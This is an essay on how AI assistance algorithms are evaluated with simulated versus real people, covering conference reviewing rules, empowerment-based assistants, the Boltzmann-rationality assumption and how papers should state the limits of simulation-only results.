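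Methods that avoid a control group have the opposite bias. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with the coding assistant Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that the work went between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is much lower. One likely reason is that people use AI for small extra tasks they would never have done by hand. The second trial probably underestimates the gain and the records probably overestimate it, but they cover different people, so they don't give reliable limits for either group.

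### Results that arrive after the model has changed

The first METR trial, which ran from February to June 2025 mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, found that AI slowed developers down. By February 2026, METR believed that developers were probably benefiting more from AI than the trial had found. The result is still evidence about those tools and those developers, but it is out of date as an estimate of the effect of current AI.

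Reviews add further delay. The 2024 meta-analysis appeared 16 months after the end of the period it covered, and by then many people were using a different kind of AI. The automated update combines studies faster, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the delays from running experiments and publishing the results remain.

Some findings from user studies outlast the models tested. The developers' mistaken estimates are evidence about how well people can judge the time a tool saves them, and a faster tool wouldn't necessarily improve their judgment. Findings about the size of a benefit become outdated sooner, because the benefit depends directly on what the system can do.

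Repeating the same study with each new model can become unreliable as the models improve. In the second METR trial, more developers refused to work without AI tools as the tools got better, so a comparison that had worked in early 2025 became unreliable within a year. Simulated humans never refuse the control condition, but they can't show how much the tools were helping the developers who refused.

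## What NeurIPS-style venues ask for, and whether user studies follow

A good user study takes months of work, so whether researchers run one depends partly on whether they can publish without it. The 2026 reviewing guidance for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the best-known machine-learning conferences, does not require papers on assistance algorithms to include tests with real people. All three conferences tell reviewers to check that a paper's results support its claims, so whether a paper needs a user study depends on whether its reviewers read "helps the user" as a claim about people.

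### Contribution types at NeurIPS

In 2026, NeurIPS began asking authors to label each main-track paper with one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). All five types use the same review form, but reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. NeurIPS expects most papers to be General, and for these, reviewers consider whether theory or experiments support the claims.

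In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) says that "a theory paper shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments." This would cover the off-switch proof and the impossibility result of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. Reviewers mainly judge whether the proofs are correct, but they also judge whether the assumptions are appropriate, partly by the norms of the existing literature. This makes it easy to keep using a familiar human model. Researchers commonly assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, so a new paper that assumes the same follows the norm whether or not people behave that way.

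Concept & Feasibility is for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper. One of the conference's examples is capsule networks, a type of neural network whose inventors tested it mainly on images of handwritten digits. The first paper on assistance games might have qualified too, but a modest improvement to a known assistance algorithm would not be original enough. A paper of this type must still strongly support its claims, so it can propose a new way of helping people without a user study, but it can't claim that the method already helps them.

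A Use-Inspired paper must address an existing need of users outside the NeurIPS community. Its methods and measurements have to suit that need, and reviewers expect comparisons with any common approach that doesn't use machine learning. For a robot arm on a wheelchair, the common approach is for the person to steer it unaided, so this rule comes close to requiring a test of augmentation. Authors could still run that comparison with a simulated user, because the guidelines don't require the intended users to try the system. Both of the conference's examples, one on the height of forests and one on climate, can be checked against physical measurements or an existing climate model, so they don't help authors decide how to evaluate a system meant to help someone.

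Researchers whose user study finds no benefit could submit it under Negative Results, but only if the result is surprising and they can explain it through deeper analysis. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots might qualify, but a study of 12 people that found no significant difference between two assistants probably wouldn't. That standard is reasonable for a selective conference, but it leaves few places to publish small studies that find no benefit. If these studies stay unpublished, reviews such as those by Vaccaro and colleagues will overestimate the benefits of AI assistance.

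NeurIPS (2026) also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, which lists "Human-Centered and Interaction-Based Evaluation" as a contribution type that includes user studies. Reviewers assess how rigorous the study is and how clearly the paper describes the participants and tasks, and they must check for ethics approval and fair pay. A researcher could submit the first user study of another group's algorithm here, but it would need to offer new insight into how people and AI interact.

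Authors who have both an algorithm and a user study can't safely split them into two simultaneous papers. NeurIPS (2026) says in its handbook that it treats other submissions with overlapping authors as prior work, and that it may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental.

### What the checklist covers

Every NeurIPS submission includes a checklist on research practice. It grew out of a reproducibility checklist that the conference introduced in 2019 and a statement on broader impacts that it added in 2020, the year it published *AvE*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that they wanted to combine the two and cover other parts of responsible research. Most of their questions asked whether authors had disclosed something, and answering "no" was not grounds for rejection.

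The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines had three questions for authors who had done research with people: whether they had included the full instructions to participants, described the risks and any ethics approval, and reported the hourly wage and the total paid. The current checklist, in the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, covers the same matters in two of its 16 questions. Authors who ran no user study mark both as not applicable. Neither year's questions cover whether the paper's claims made such a study necessary.

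Under a more relevant checklist item, authors must say whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match what the paper contributes. According to the guidelines, claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings." A paper that tested its method only on a scripted simulated human would break this rule if its abstract said that the method helps people. It could still describe helping people as a long-term aim if it made clear that it hadn't achieved this. The 2022 NeurIPS guidelines already had nearly the same rule.

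Under the item on limitations, authors should also state their strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice and say what would happen if they did. For an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rational people, this would include the case where a confusing display makes someone choose worse than chance. Under the conference's code of ethics, authors should assess how well their datasets represent the intended population, which matters for simulated humans trained on recordings of a few players.

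Authors complete the checklist themselves, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but its scoring guide gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. A reviewer may therefore mark a paper down because no real person has used its assistant, though not for admitting this.

The page limit also makes it harder to add a user study. Submissions have nine pages of main text, and authors may not move experiments that are critical to their main claims into an appendix. A paper that claims to benefit people has to fit its user study into those nine pages along with the algorithm, the proofs and the simulations.

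### What reviewers can ask authors to add

ICML (2026) similarly tells reviewers to check that proofs rest on reasonable assumptions, that experiments test the stated hypotheses and that empirical claims follow from the results. Reviewers rate soundness separately from significance, so an important goal can't make up for weak evidence. ICML published both position papers that called for more evaluation of people and AI together, but it has not made their proposals a rule for papers on new methods.

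ICLR's (2025) guide for the 2026 conference asks reviewers to decide whether theoretical or empirical results support a paper's claims. It doesn't require the paper to beat the best existing method. Reviewers may request additional experiments, but these should be limited in scope, help validate results already in the paper and leave its content largely unchanged. A first user study would usually go well beyond those limits. A reviewer who follows this guidance can object that a simulation doesn't support a claim about people, but shouldn't expect the authors to run a user study in response.

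NeurIPS likewise tells area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, to steer authors away from unreasonable requests for experiments. The timetable would prevent most new user studies anyway. In 2026, authors received reviews on July 22, had until July 27 to write a first response, and could continue discussion until August 3. Even with ethics approval already in place, the 29 sessions in Siu and colleagues' Hanabi study would have taken roughly 45 to 70 hours.

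A reviewer who thinks a user study is missing can therefore realistically either recommend rejection or ask the authors to narrow their claims. Asking for narrower claims is better when the algorithm is interesting in its own right, and the editing may take an hour. At ICLR, authors can revise the paper during the discussion, so reviewers can check the changes. NeurIPS doesn't allow revisions at that stage, so its reviewers must rely on the authors' promise to change the final version.

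### Conferences where studies with people are common

Research with human participants is more common at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction, but even there not every paper is a user study. HRI 2026 had separate full-paper tracks for Theory and Methods, Design, Technical, Systems, and User Studies, and the call for papers for HRI 2027 has the same five. A researcher with a new algorithm for a robot arm can submit it to the Technical track without presenting it as a user study.

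HRI's rules on research with people, like those at NeurIPS, concern how it is done. HRI's *Important Dates* refers authors to a policy on human participants from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes the conference's papers. Violating the policy can lead to retraction. Researchers in the field are also trying to improve how they report such work. For example, the HRI 2026 program includes a paper on the RUSH Checklist, a standard framework for reporting user studies.

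Studies with people are routine at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 conference. The number of participants ranged from 1 to 916,000, and the most common number was 12.

Suppose that 12 people each do a task with and without an assistant, and that their two scores have a correlation of 0.5. From the formula for studies of this kind, the smallest effect they can reliably detect is

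d = √(15.7 × 0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.81

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues reports an average augmentation effect of 0.53. A study of 12 people would miss a true effect of that size more than half the time. Many CHI studies are interviews or early explorations, for which this calculation is irrelevant and 12 people may be plenty. But if machine-learning conferences also expected papers to include participants, without considering what each study is supposed to show, they would probably get many studies of about this size.

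### How reviewers judged one assistance paper

The written rules leave a lot to reviewers' judgment. NeurIPS has published the four reviews of *AvE*, the 2020 paper on helping people by widening their options, and they show how one set of reviewers used that judgment.

The paper's user study was based on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. A copilot shared the controls. It couldn't see where the pad was, but it could see the player's last 20 actions. Its training reward had two parts:

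reward = landing reward + c × estimated empowerment

The number c sets how much weight the copilot gives to keeping options open. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long during a game, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. The program simulates many random action sequences of equal length from the spacecraft's current position and measures how widely their end points are spread. A steady spacecraft high up has many more possible futures than one tumbling near the ground, so the bonus rewards the copilot for stabilizing the spacecraft, which makes it easier for the player to steer.

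Before the study, the copilots trained with a simulated pilot that tended to repeat its last action. Each copilot then flew 50 episodes with a person. The 20 participants landed about twice as often with the empowerment copilot as with the ordinary one. The simulated pilot had done about equally well with both. If Du and colleagues had tested only with the simulated pilot, they would have concluded that empowerment made no difference in this game.

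All four reviewers of the paper by Du and colleagues counted the evaluation with people among its strengths. One called it a great inclusion and "not something I've seen in many other papers." The Overcooked paper by Carroll and colleagues, at the same conference a year earlier, had also included a user study, with 60 people.

The main criticism was about the proxy. Three of the reviewers wanted a better account of how it differs from true empowerment and when it fails. True empowerment can be written as a difference:

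empowerment = (uncertainty about the outcome) − (uncertainty that remains once the action is known)

The proxy measures only the spread of outcomes, which is closer to the first term. If two buttons each send you to the left or right room by a coin toss, your choice of button has no influence, so your empowerment is zero. But the proxy gives this case the same score as one where each button leads to a different room, because the end points are equally spread out.

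One reviewer gave a more worrying example. A wheelchair user who takes a pedestrian crossing almost always ends up on the other side of the road, while crossing in the middle of traffic has many possible outcomes. An assistant that seeks a wide spread of outcomes might therefore favor crossing in traffic. Du and colleagues accepted that the proxy can go wrong when some situations are noisier than others.

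They also ran the proxy on the block-moving grid, where the exact calculation is possible, and the success rate fell by only about 1 percent. This reviewer found the new experiment convincing and raised the score above the acceptance threshold. Another reviewer still favored acceptance but lowered the score slightly because the paper hadn't explored the method rigorously enough. Both reviewers changed their scores because of how well the authors understood their method, not because of the number of participants.

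Two reviewers questioned what the experiment with people showed. One noted that the results came from the proxy, but the paper sometimes discussed them as if they applied to empowerment in general. The same reviewer doubted the claim that the copilots learned alongside the players, because the copilots had already trained with a simulated pilot and the paper didn't compare them before and after their 50 episodes with a person. This reviewer later noted the authors' reply hadn't addressed these concerns.

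The other pointed out that a copilot that was rewarded for landing and could see the player's recent actions could learn to guess where the pad was. In that case the copilot combines empowerment with a form of goal inference. The user study is evidence for that combination and can't show how well people would do with an assistant that ignores their goal.

No reviewer objected that the study never had people land without a copilot. Evidently, a study with real people can impress reviewers without testing the claim that matters most to a user, that the assistance helps.

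These reviews concern a single paper from 2020, before NeurIPS had contribution types or its current checklist, so they can't show how reviewers usually treat work on assistance. A researcher could find out by counting how often reviewers of many such papers cite the lack of a user study as a weakness. But NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, while they publish those of all accepted papers. The count would therefore miss many papers that were rejected partly because they lacked a user study.

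### From the landing game to programming assistants

One reviewer predicted that *AvE* would lead to many follow-ups. Two of those follow-ups show how irregularly tests with people can appear in a line of research.

| Paper | Main task | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| *AvE* (2020) | Moving blocks, landing a spacecraft | 20 people, landing game only |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) | Harder versions of the block task | None |
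| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) | Writing computer programs | 18 people |

The 2024 paper appeared at NeurIPS and used only simulated humans, although it came after a successful user study. The team must have had the experience to run one, since Anca Dragan, who worked on the off-switch game, is an author of all three papers.

The 2024 paper nevertheless found that the 2020 method fails on harder versions of the grid, which the earlier user study had not shown. One of the 2020 reviewers had raised this kind of concern, saying it was unclear how the method would scale to more complex situations. The user study couldn't have revealed the failure, because its 20 participants played a different game, a landing game with few possible actions. Further simulation was a sensible next step for finding where the method fails, but it left open whether people would benefit from the improved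 version.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They object that many assistants try to complete the whole task instead of leaving important decisions to the person. Their method, Empower, trains a model on existing text without human ratings. According to the abstract, it increased a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent compared with a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

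The abstract also reports a user study in which 18 people compared the new assistant with a strong alternative and preferred the new one 78 percent of the time (p = 0.015). These figures match a one-sided test with 14 of the 18 choosing the new assistant. A two-sided test would give about 0.03, still below the usual threshold. With so few people, the share of similar programmers who would prefer the new assistant could be anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent.

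The new assistant made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a rate 31 percent higher. Multiplying these gives

0.62 × 1.31 ≈ 0.81

If we can combine the averages this way, people accepted about 19 percent fewer suggestions in total. That may suit a programmer who wants the assistant to stay out of the way. But the higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that people got more help, since an assistant can raise it by offering only its highest-confidence suggestions.

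The headline figures for people measure preference and acceptance, while the figure for the simulated programmer measures problem solving, so we can't subtract one from the other to find the sim-to-real gap. The reported comparison is also between two assistants, so it doesn't establish augmentation.

The 2025 study by Ellis and colleagues shares many researchers and a general idea with the 2024 paper, which had no user study, but it tested a different algorithm on a different task. It therefore doesn't show whether the 2024 algorithm helps people. The assistance-game researchers did better, since their 2024 workshop paper on the house-building game led to a user study of AssistanceZero the following year.

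### Counts from explainable AI

Two short sequences of papers are too few to show how often user studies follow. No one appears to have published a count of how many papers on assistance algorithms include a user study, or of how many are followed by one. The nearest counts come from explainable AI, which develops ways to help people understand a model's decisions.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Ashley Suh and colleagues (2025), gives the lowest figure. (This is a different Suh from the researcher who trained writing assistants with simulated users.) The team found 18,254 papers that contained keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 also contained terms suggesting that people helped evaluate a technique, and 128 of those reported some kind of study with people.

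*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers from major AI conferences that introduced a method for explaining models. About one in five included an evaluation with users, while one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples of explanations that looked good. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane et al., 2021) surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have changed a decision, for example that a bank would have approved their loan if they had earned $5,000 more. Researchers had tested 21 percent of these methods with users.

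| Count | What it covers | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | More than 300 conference papers, each introducing a method | About 20% |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 methods for counterfactual explanations | 21% |

The lowest figure is roughly 30 times smaller than the others mainly because the 18,254 papers include papers that mention explainability without proposing a way to explain anything. For instance, a medical paper might use an existing method to show which symptoms influenced a prediction, and there may have been no reason to test that method on people again. A search for particular terms will also miss studies described in other words. One in five is the more relevant estimate of how often the inventors of a new method test it with people.

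Even that figure may not apply to assistance research. Researchers can evaluate an explanation of a model without involving a person, for example by measuring how accurately a short list of rules reproduces the model's decisions. An assistance algorithm needs somebody to assist, so its inventors may think about users earlier, which would make user studies more common. But they can also test the method on a simulated human, an option that was less common in explainable AI, and that would make user studies rarer.

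None of these counts measures whether promised user studies are later carried out, because a survey of papers records only what each contained at publication. If one in five methods has a user study at publication, the other four might all get one within three years, or none might. The survey by Keane and colleagues comes closest because it counts methods, but it doesn't follow them over time.

To measure how often user studies follow in research on assistance, researchers could collect the papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed an algorithm and tested it only on simulated humans. They would note which papers named a user study as future work, then check whether anyone had tested those algorithms with people within five years. If the true rate were 20 percent, an estimate from 100 papers would usually be within 8 percentage points of it.

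They would also have to decide in advance whether a follow-up study must test the same algorithm or can test a successor based on the same idea. The 2025 programming study, which came within about a year of the 2024 empowerment paper, counts only under the second definition. Reporting the follow-up rate under both definitions would show how often researchers return to test what they published and how often they move on to a new method first.

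## What a paper without a user study should state

A reviewer who asks authors to narrow their claims needs to know what the narrower version should contain. NeurIPS already asks authors to state their strong assumptions and say what happens if those fail, but this rule doesn't show how much detail is enough. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the 2024 paper by Vivek Myers and four co-authors, is a good example. It has a theorem, two sets of experiments with simulated humans, and one sentence acknowledging the lack of a user study.

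### Measuring a person's influence on the future

The assistant in this paper doesn't try to work out what the person wants. It learns to act so that the person's actions have more influence on what happens later. For a person in situation s who takes action a, the influence is

I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

where s⁺ is a later state. The fraction compares how likely that state is once the action is known with how likely it was before. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The assistant tries to maximize the sum of these influences over time, which Myers and colleagues call effective empowerment:

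effective empowerment = I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

The number γ is between 0 and 1. It reduces the weight of later actions and sets how far ahead the later state is. At γ = 0.9, the later state is about ten steps ahead on average.

In their 2020 paper, Du and colleagues defined empowerment as the most influence a person could have under any way of choosing actions. Effective empowerment counts only the influence of the person's actual behavior. Suppose someone stands at a fork where each path leads to a different room. Their empowerment under the 2020 definition is 1 bit. Their effective empowerment at the fork is also 1 bit if they take each path half the time, but only 0.47 bits if they go left 90 percent of the time. If they always went left, it would be zero, even if the left room was where they wanted to be.

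To estimate influence, the program learns to match situations with the futures that followed them, once with the person's latest action as an input and once without. The action had influence if it makes the real future easier to pick out, and the assistant's reward is the difference between the scores with and without the action. The assistant then improves by trial and error over many rounds with the simulated human.

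### What the theorem requires

More influence doesn't necessarily mean that a person gets more of what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a link between the two in their Theorem 3.1:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, and e is about 2.718. J is the average reward the person earns across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger β means a more reliable person, as in the shared-autonomy work by Zurek and colleagues. Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the reward:

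J ≥ (e/β) × √E

With β = 2, an effective empowerment E of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.68, while 0.04 guarantees only 0.27. Raising E therefore raises the guaranteed minimum, but the person's actual reward may already be well above it, so an assistant could raise E without doing the person any good. The theorem also doesn't compare the person's reward with and without the assistant.

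The result depends on three assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational.
- The person's possible goals are spread uniformly over states, so no state is more likely than another to be one they value.
- Every state can be reached from the start.

It also requires γ to be "sufficiently large", without giving a value. The standard setting in the experiments was 0.9.

The second assumption does not fit a kitchen well, because people there are more likely to want a finished soup than an onion on the floor. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of goals with a correction. The third assumption suits games that restart, but it is harder to defend for a robot that can break a glass, because the proof relies on the effects of early actions fading with time.

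The proof depends most on the assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational. In the first step, the horizon is so long that one action no longer affects the distant future directly, so the action predicts distant states only because it reveals the person's goal. The second step uses the Boltzmann assumption to show that an action reveals much about the goal only if the goal makes some actions considerably better than others. High influence therefore implies that the person has something substantial to gain.

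The second step fails for people who act out of habit, because they aren't Boltzmann-rational. Suppose half of all people turn left at every fork, the other half turn right, and neither direction brings any reward. A person's first turn then predicts where they will be much later, so effective empowerment is above zero although the reward is zero, and the inequality doesn't hold.

### Scores with a simulated cook

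The first experiments used the block-moving grid, and the second set used Overcooked, the cooking game from Carroll and colleagues' study. A simulated human prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates around the kitchen. Myers and colleagues report these average scores on three kitchen layouts:

| Layout | New method | Random assistant | Assistant that infers the reward | 2020 method |
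|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 59.36 | 60.33 | 36.71 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 6.02 | 5.96 | 5.69 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 69.26 | 39.24 | 5.13 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21, 40 and 32 percent. Neither of the other two methods clearly beat the random assistant on any layout, and both did much worse than it in the Cramped Room, so an assistant can easily do harm in a small kitchen. The random assistant is therefore an awkward baseline, since it may help the cook by accident or get in the way, and the table has no score for the cook alone. The experiment shows that the new method is a better partner for this simulated cook than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the method augments even this cook.

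### One sentence about real people

In their discussion of limitations, Myers and colleagues write that their experiments "do not test our method against real humans", and that real people may behave differently from the simulated ones. This disclosure is accurate and more informative than what many papers offer. It tells readers that nobody has used the assistant and that the results might not carry over to real people.

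But the sentence doesn't identify the simulated humans, how people might differ from them, or which of the paper's results would change if they did. It could appear unchanged in almost any paper that relies on simulation. The future work listed after it includes faster learning and settings where the assistant sees less of the person's situation, but not a user study.

The same paragraph has a better example, which gives an assumption, when it fails and the likely result. The method assumes that the person and the assistant have the same information about the state of the world. Myers and colleagues explain that if the assistant can restrict what it observes, it might earn reward without helping.

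*REAL ML* (Smith et al., 2022) is a set of guided activities for recognizing, exploring and articulating the limitations of machine-learning research. Smith and colleagues designed and tested it with 30 researchers from machine learning and nearby fields, because machine learning had no well-developed norms for discussing limitations. The sentence about real humans is an example of recognizing a limitation without exploring it, while the passage about shared information does some of the exploring.

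ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language technology, also asks authors to point out strong assumptions, say how robust the results are when those assumptions fail, and consider how they might fail in practice. Its example is a speech-to-text system that may be unreliable for captioning online lectures because it can't handle technical jargon. A statement about simulated humans can likewise give a use, a failure and its cause.

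### From the admission to a fuller statement

The paper relies on at least three different humans, and each supports a different result.

| Result | Human model | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.1 | Boltzmann-rational, with goals spread uniformly | Assumed |
| Block-moving scores | A program trying to reach a square | The benchmark from the 2020 paper, with more blocks |
| Overcooked scores | A program that imitates recorded players | An earlier paper by Laidlaw and Dragan |

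Myers and colleagues omit two details that they could have given in a sentence each. For the block-moving task, they state the simulated human's aim but not the rule by which it chooses its steps, so a reader would have to look in the code. They also announce experiments in which the human learns alongside the assistant, but don't say which results, if any, come from them.

The source of the Overcooked player matters most because it contains evidence against the theorem's main assumption. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested how well several models of human behavior predicted the next action of real people playing Overcooked. The Boltzmann-rational model was no more accurate than random guessing on any of the three layouts, two of which also appear in the table of scores. The program that learned from recordings did much better.

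Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the failure with a person who can walk to work by three routes, the middle one being the shortest. For four days the person takes a longer one. A Boltzmann model given the goal of getting to work quickly still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best choice as independent of the earlier ones, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. Lowering β doesn't fix this, since it makes the predicted behavior more random when the real behavior is consistent.

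The theorem still holds for people who meet its assumptions, but the best available evidence suggests that Overcooked players don't. Anca Dragan is an author of both papers. A reader who sees a theorem followed by successful experiments may assume that the experiments confirm the theorem's assumptions. But the Overcooked experiments used a different human model, which predicts people better precisely because it isn't Boltzmann-rational.

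Some evidence also supports using the simulated cook. Laidlaw and Dragan cite Carroll and colleagues' finding that results with such a player correlated well with results from real people, and they tested their own assistants with a player trained on recordings that the assistants hadn't used. Myers and colleagues describe no separate player for testing. Suh and colleagues found that writing assistants' scores can be badly inflated when they are tested with the same simulated user they practiced with.

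A fuller statement would also list behavior that the human model leaves out. The simulated cook is based on recordings of people playing with other people, and its habits are fixed, so it can't adapt to the assistant over several games or come to trust it too much. In the Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waits for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then adds another to the same pot, although a second pot is nearly full. This works with a cook who keeps adding onions. A person who has learned to rely on the assistant might wait for it to start, leaving both standing still. A person might also get annoyed that nobody has finished the nearly full pot. Nobody has observed either problem, but a user study could test for both.

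The simulated cook also never changes its goal, and the theorem assumes a goal that is drawn once and stays fixed. Leaving out goal changes might make the method look worse than it is. An assistant that never guesses the goal has no wrong guess to abandon when the person changes their mind. It may therefore cope better than one that infers the goal, but the reported scores don't show whether it does.

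Authors don't need to recruit anyone to test how much their results depend on the human model. They could keep the trained assistants fixed and replace the cook with others: one trained on different recordings, one that pauses until the assistant acts, and one that switches tasks halfway. They could also use Laidlaw and Dragan's model, which gives each simulated person a complete way of playing, with better ways more likely, so each person makes their own mistakes consistently. It predicted real players nearly as well as the program trained on recordings and needed far less data. If the new method beat the random assistant with all of these cooks, the result would depend much less on the choice of cook. If it won with only one, readers should know that before anyone plans a user study.

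The last part of the statement should describe a test that the claim could fail. For this paper, people could play each layout alone and with the assistant, in a balanced order. Including the random assistant would also show whether the simulated ranking holds with people. The assistant would have to be trained beforehand, since each run took five to ten hours of computing, which is too much trial and error for participants to sit through.

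If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, a study of about 32 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation. If the assistant makes no difference, the same study has about an 80 percent chance of producing a 95 percent confidence interval that rules out a gain that large. A study of this size could therefore provide evidence against the claim as well as for it, provided the authors choose the smallest gain that matters before anyone plays.

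The following model statement illustrates how these parts fit together. Myers and colleagues did not write it, and the square brackets mark facts that only the authors could supply.

> *This statement is only an illustration.* Theorem 3.1 assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with one fixed goal, goals that are all equally likely at the start, and a task in which every state is reachable. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) found that Boltzmann-rational models predict real Overcooked players no better than random guessing, so the theorem may not apply to people playing this game. The Overcooked scores come from one simulated player, which imitates recordings of people playing together and does not adapt to the assistant, learn to rely on it or change its goal. The simulated human in the block-moving task [rule for choosing steps]. With other simulated players, the assistant's lead over a random one ranged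 from [lowest] to [highest]. These results support the claim that the assistant is a better partner than a random one for the simulated players tested, but they do not show that people do better with the assistant than alone. A study in which 32 people play both with the assistant and alone would test this. A 95 percent confidence interval entirely below a gain of half a standard deviation would count against it.

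The statement takes perhaps a third of a page. Most of it needs only facts the authors already have, and the one new experiment uses simulated players. It also gives other researchers enough detail to run the user study themselves.

### "Humans" in titles and abstracts

Many more people will read a paper's title and abstract than its limitations. NeurIPS lets authors mention aspirational goals if they make clear that the paper hasn't attained them, so "Learning to Assist Humans" is an acceptable title. It names the problem the research addresses. Requiring "simulated" in every such title would lengthen titles and wouldn't help much if the abstract made clear that the humans were simulated.

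The abstract of the 2024 paper is less clear. It calls the block-moving tasks "synthetic benchmarks" and Overcooked "a cooperative game setting", but never mentions that the cook is a program. The introduction goes further and claims that agents trained this way "can assist humans" in both benchmarks. That is a claim about results, so the rule on aspirational goals doesn't cover it. "Can assist simulated humans" would be accurate.

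The introduction also describes the objective as working "without assuming a human model". This is true of the algorithm, which doesn't need a description of how people choose. But readers could easily misread it as applying to the evidence, all of which depends on some kind of human model.

A hospital manager or a journalist probably won't understand that "human" is the name of a role in this field, like "buyer" in an economic model. Specialists will, which is one defense of using the word, and Myers and colleagues put "human" and "robot" in quotation marks at one point when they set up the problem. But even specialists can slip, as when Kulveit and colleagues listed Bansal and colleagues' calculations among empirical studies.

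Clearer wording is easy. The abstract by Ellis and colleagues, a team that includes Myers and Dragan, reports an "18-person user study" and, separately, the success rate of "a simulated human programmer". *SARI* (2022), a paper on sharing control of a robot arm over repeated use, presents theory and tests with "simulated" users, then studies with "actual" participants, and italicizes both words. It also separates two studies with non-disabled participants from a pilot study with one disabled adult who regularly operates assistive robot arms. A paper should state both whether its participants were human and whether they were the intended users, because a student operating an assistive arm with a joystick is not an intended user.

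### Boilerplate and the fear of rejection

If every paper has to include a model statement, authors may soon copy a standard one, since disclosure rules encourage this. In their published *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Garg, Prasad and colleagues (2025) answer the question about limitations with "This paper has a Limitations section." This follows the rules, because the checklist asks only where the information is. The section may be excellent, but readers can't tell that from the answer.

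Publishing checklist answers helps a little. Under ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers include their completed checklists as an appendix, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. More specific questions would probably help more. Authors can give a stock answer to "Did you discuss limitations?", but they need a different answer for each paper to "Which simulated human produced the main result, and what result with people would count against your claim?" A reviewer can quickly check an answer by asking whether it would still be true in a different paper. Authors could still choose a test so easy that their method can hardly fail, but a reader could see that they had.

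The other objection is that candor gets papers rejected. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that authors may fear this and instructs reviewers not to penalize honesty. It also warns authors that it may be worse if a reviewer finds a limitation they left out. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for openness about limitations. Under its main-track guidelines, honesty about weaknesses is also part of a paper's quality score.

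These instructions don't remove the risk. A reviewer who reads in the illustration that Boltzmann models fail in Overcooked can reasonably give the theorem less weight. An author who leaves that fact out may get a higher score from a reviewer who doesn't know the earlier paper. NeurIPS's acceptance of the 2024 paper doesn't show that disclosure is safe, because the earliest public version dates from November 2024, after the conference had made its decisions, and the sentence about real humans may not have been in the version that reviewers read.

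A conference could measure how reviewers respond to candor by giving some reviewers a paper with a full model statement and others the same paper with a one-sentence admission, then comparing the scores.

Authors who are candid about a paper's limitations when others are not are probably sometimes at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to ask for the same statement in every paper with simulated humans, since a missing one would then stand out. Authors also need space for the statement. ACL Rolling Review requires a limitations section and allows it unlimited space beyond a long paper's eight pages, so authors there don't have to cut an experiment to explain what it leaves out.
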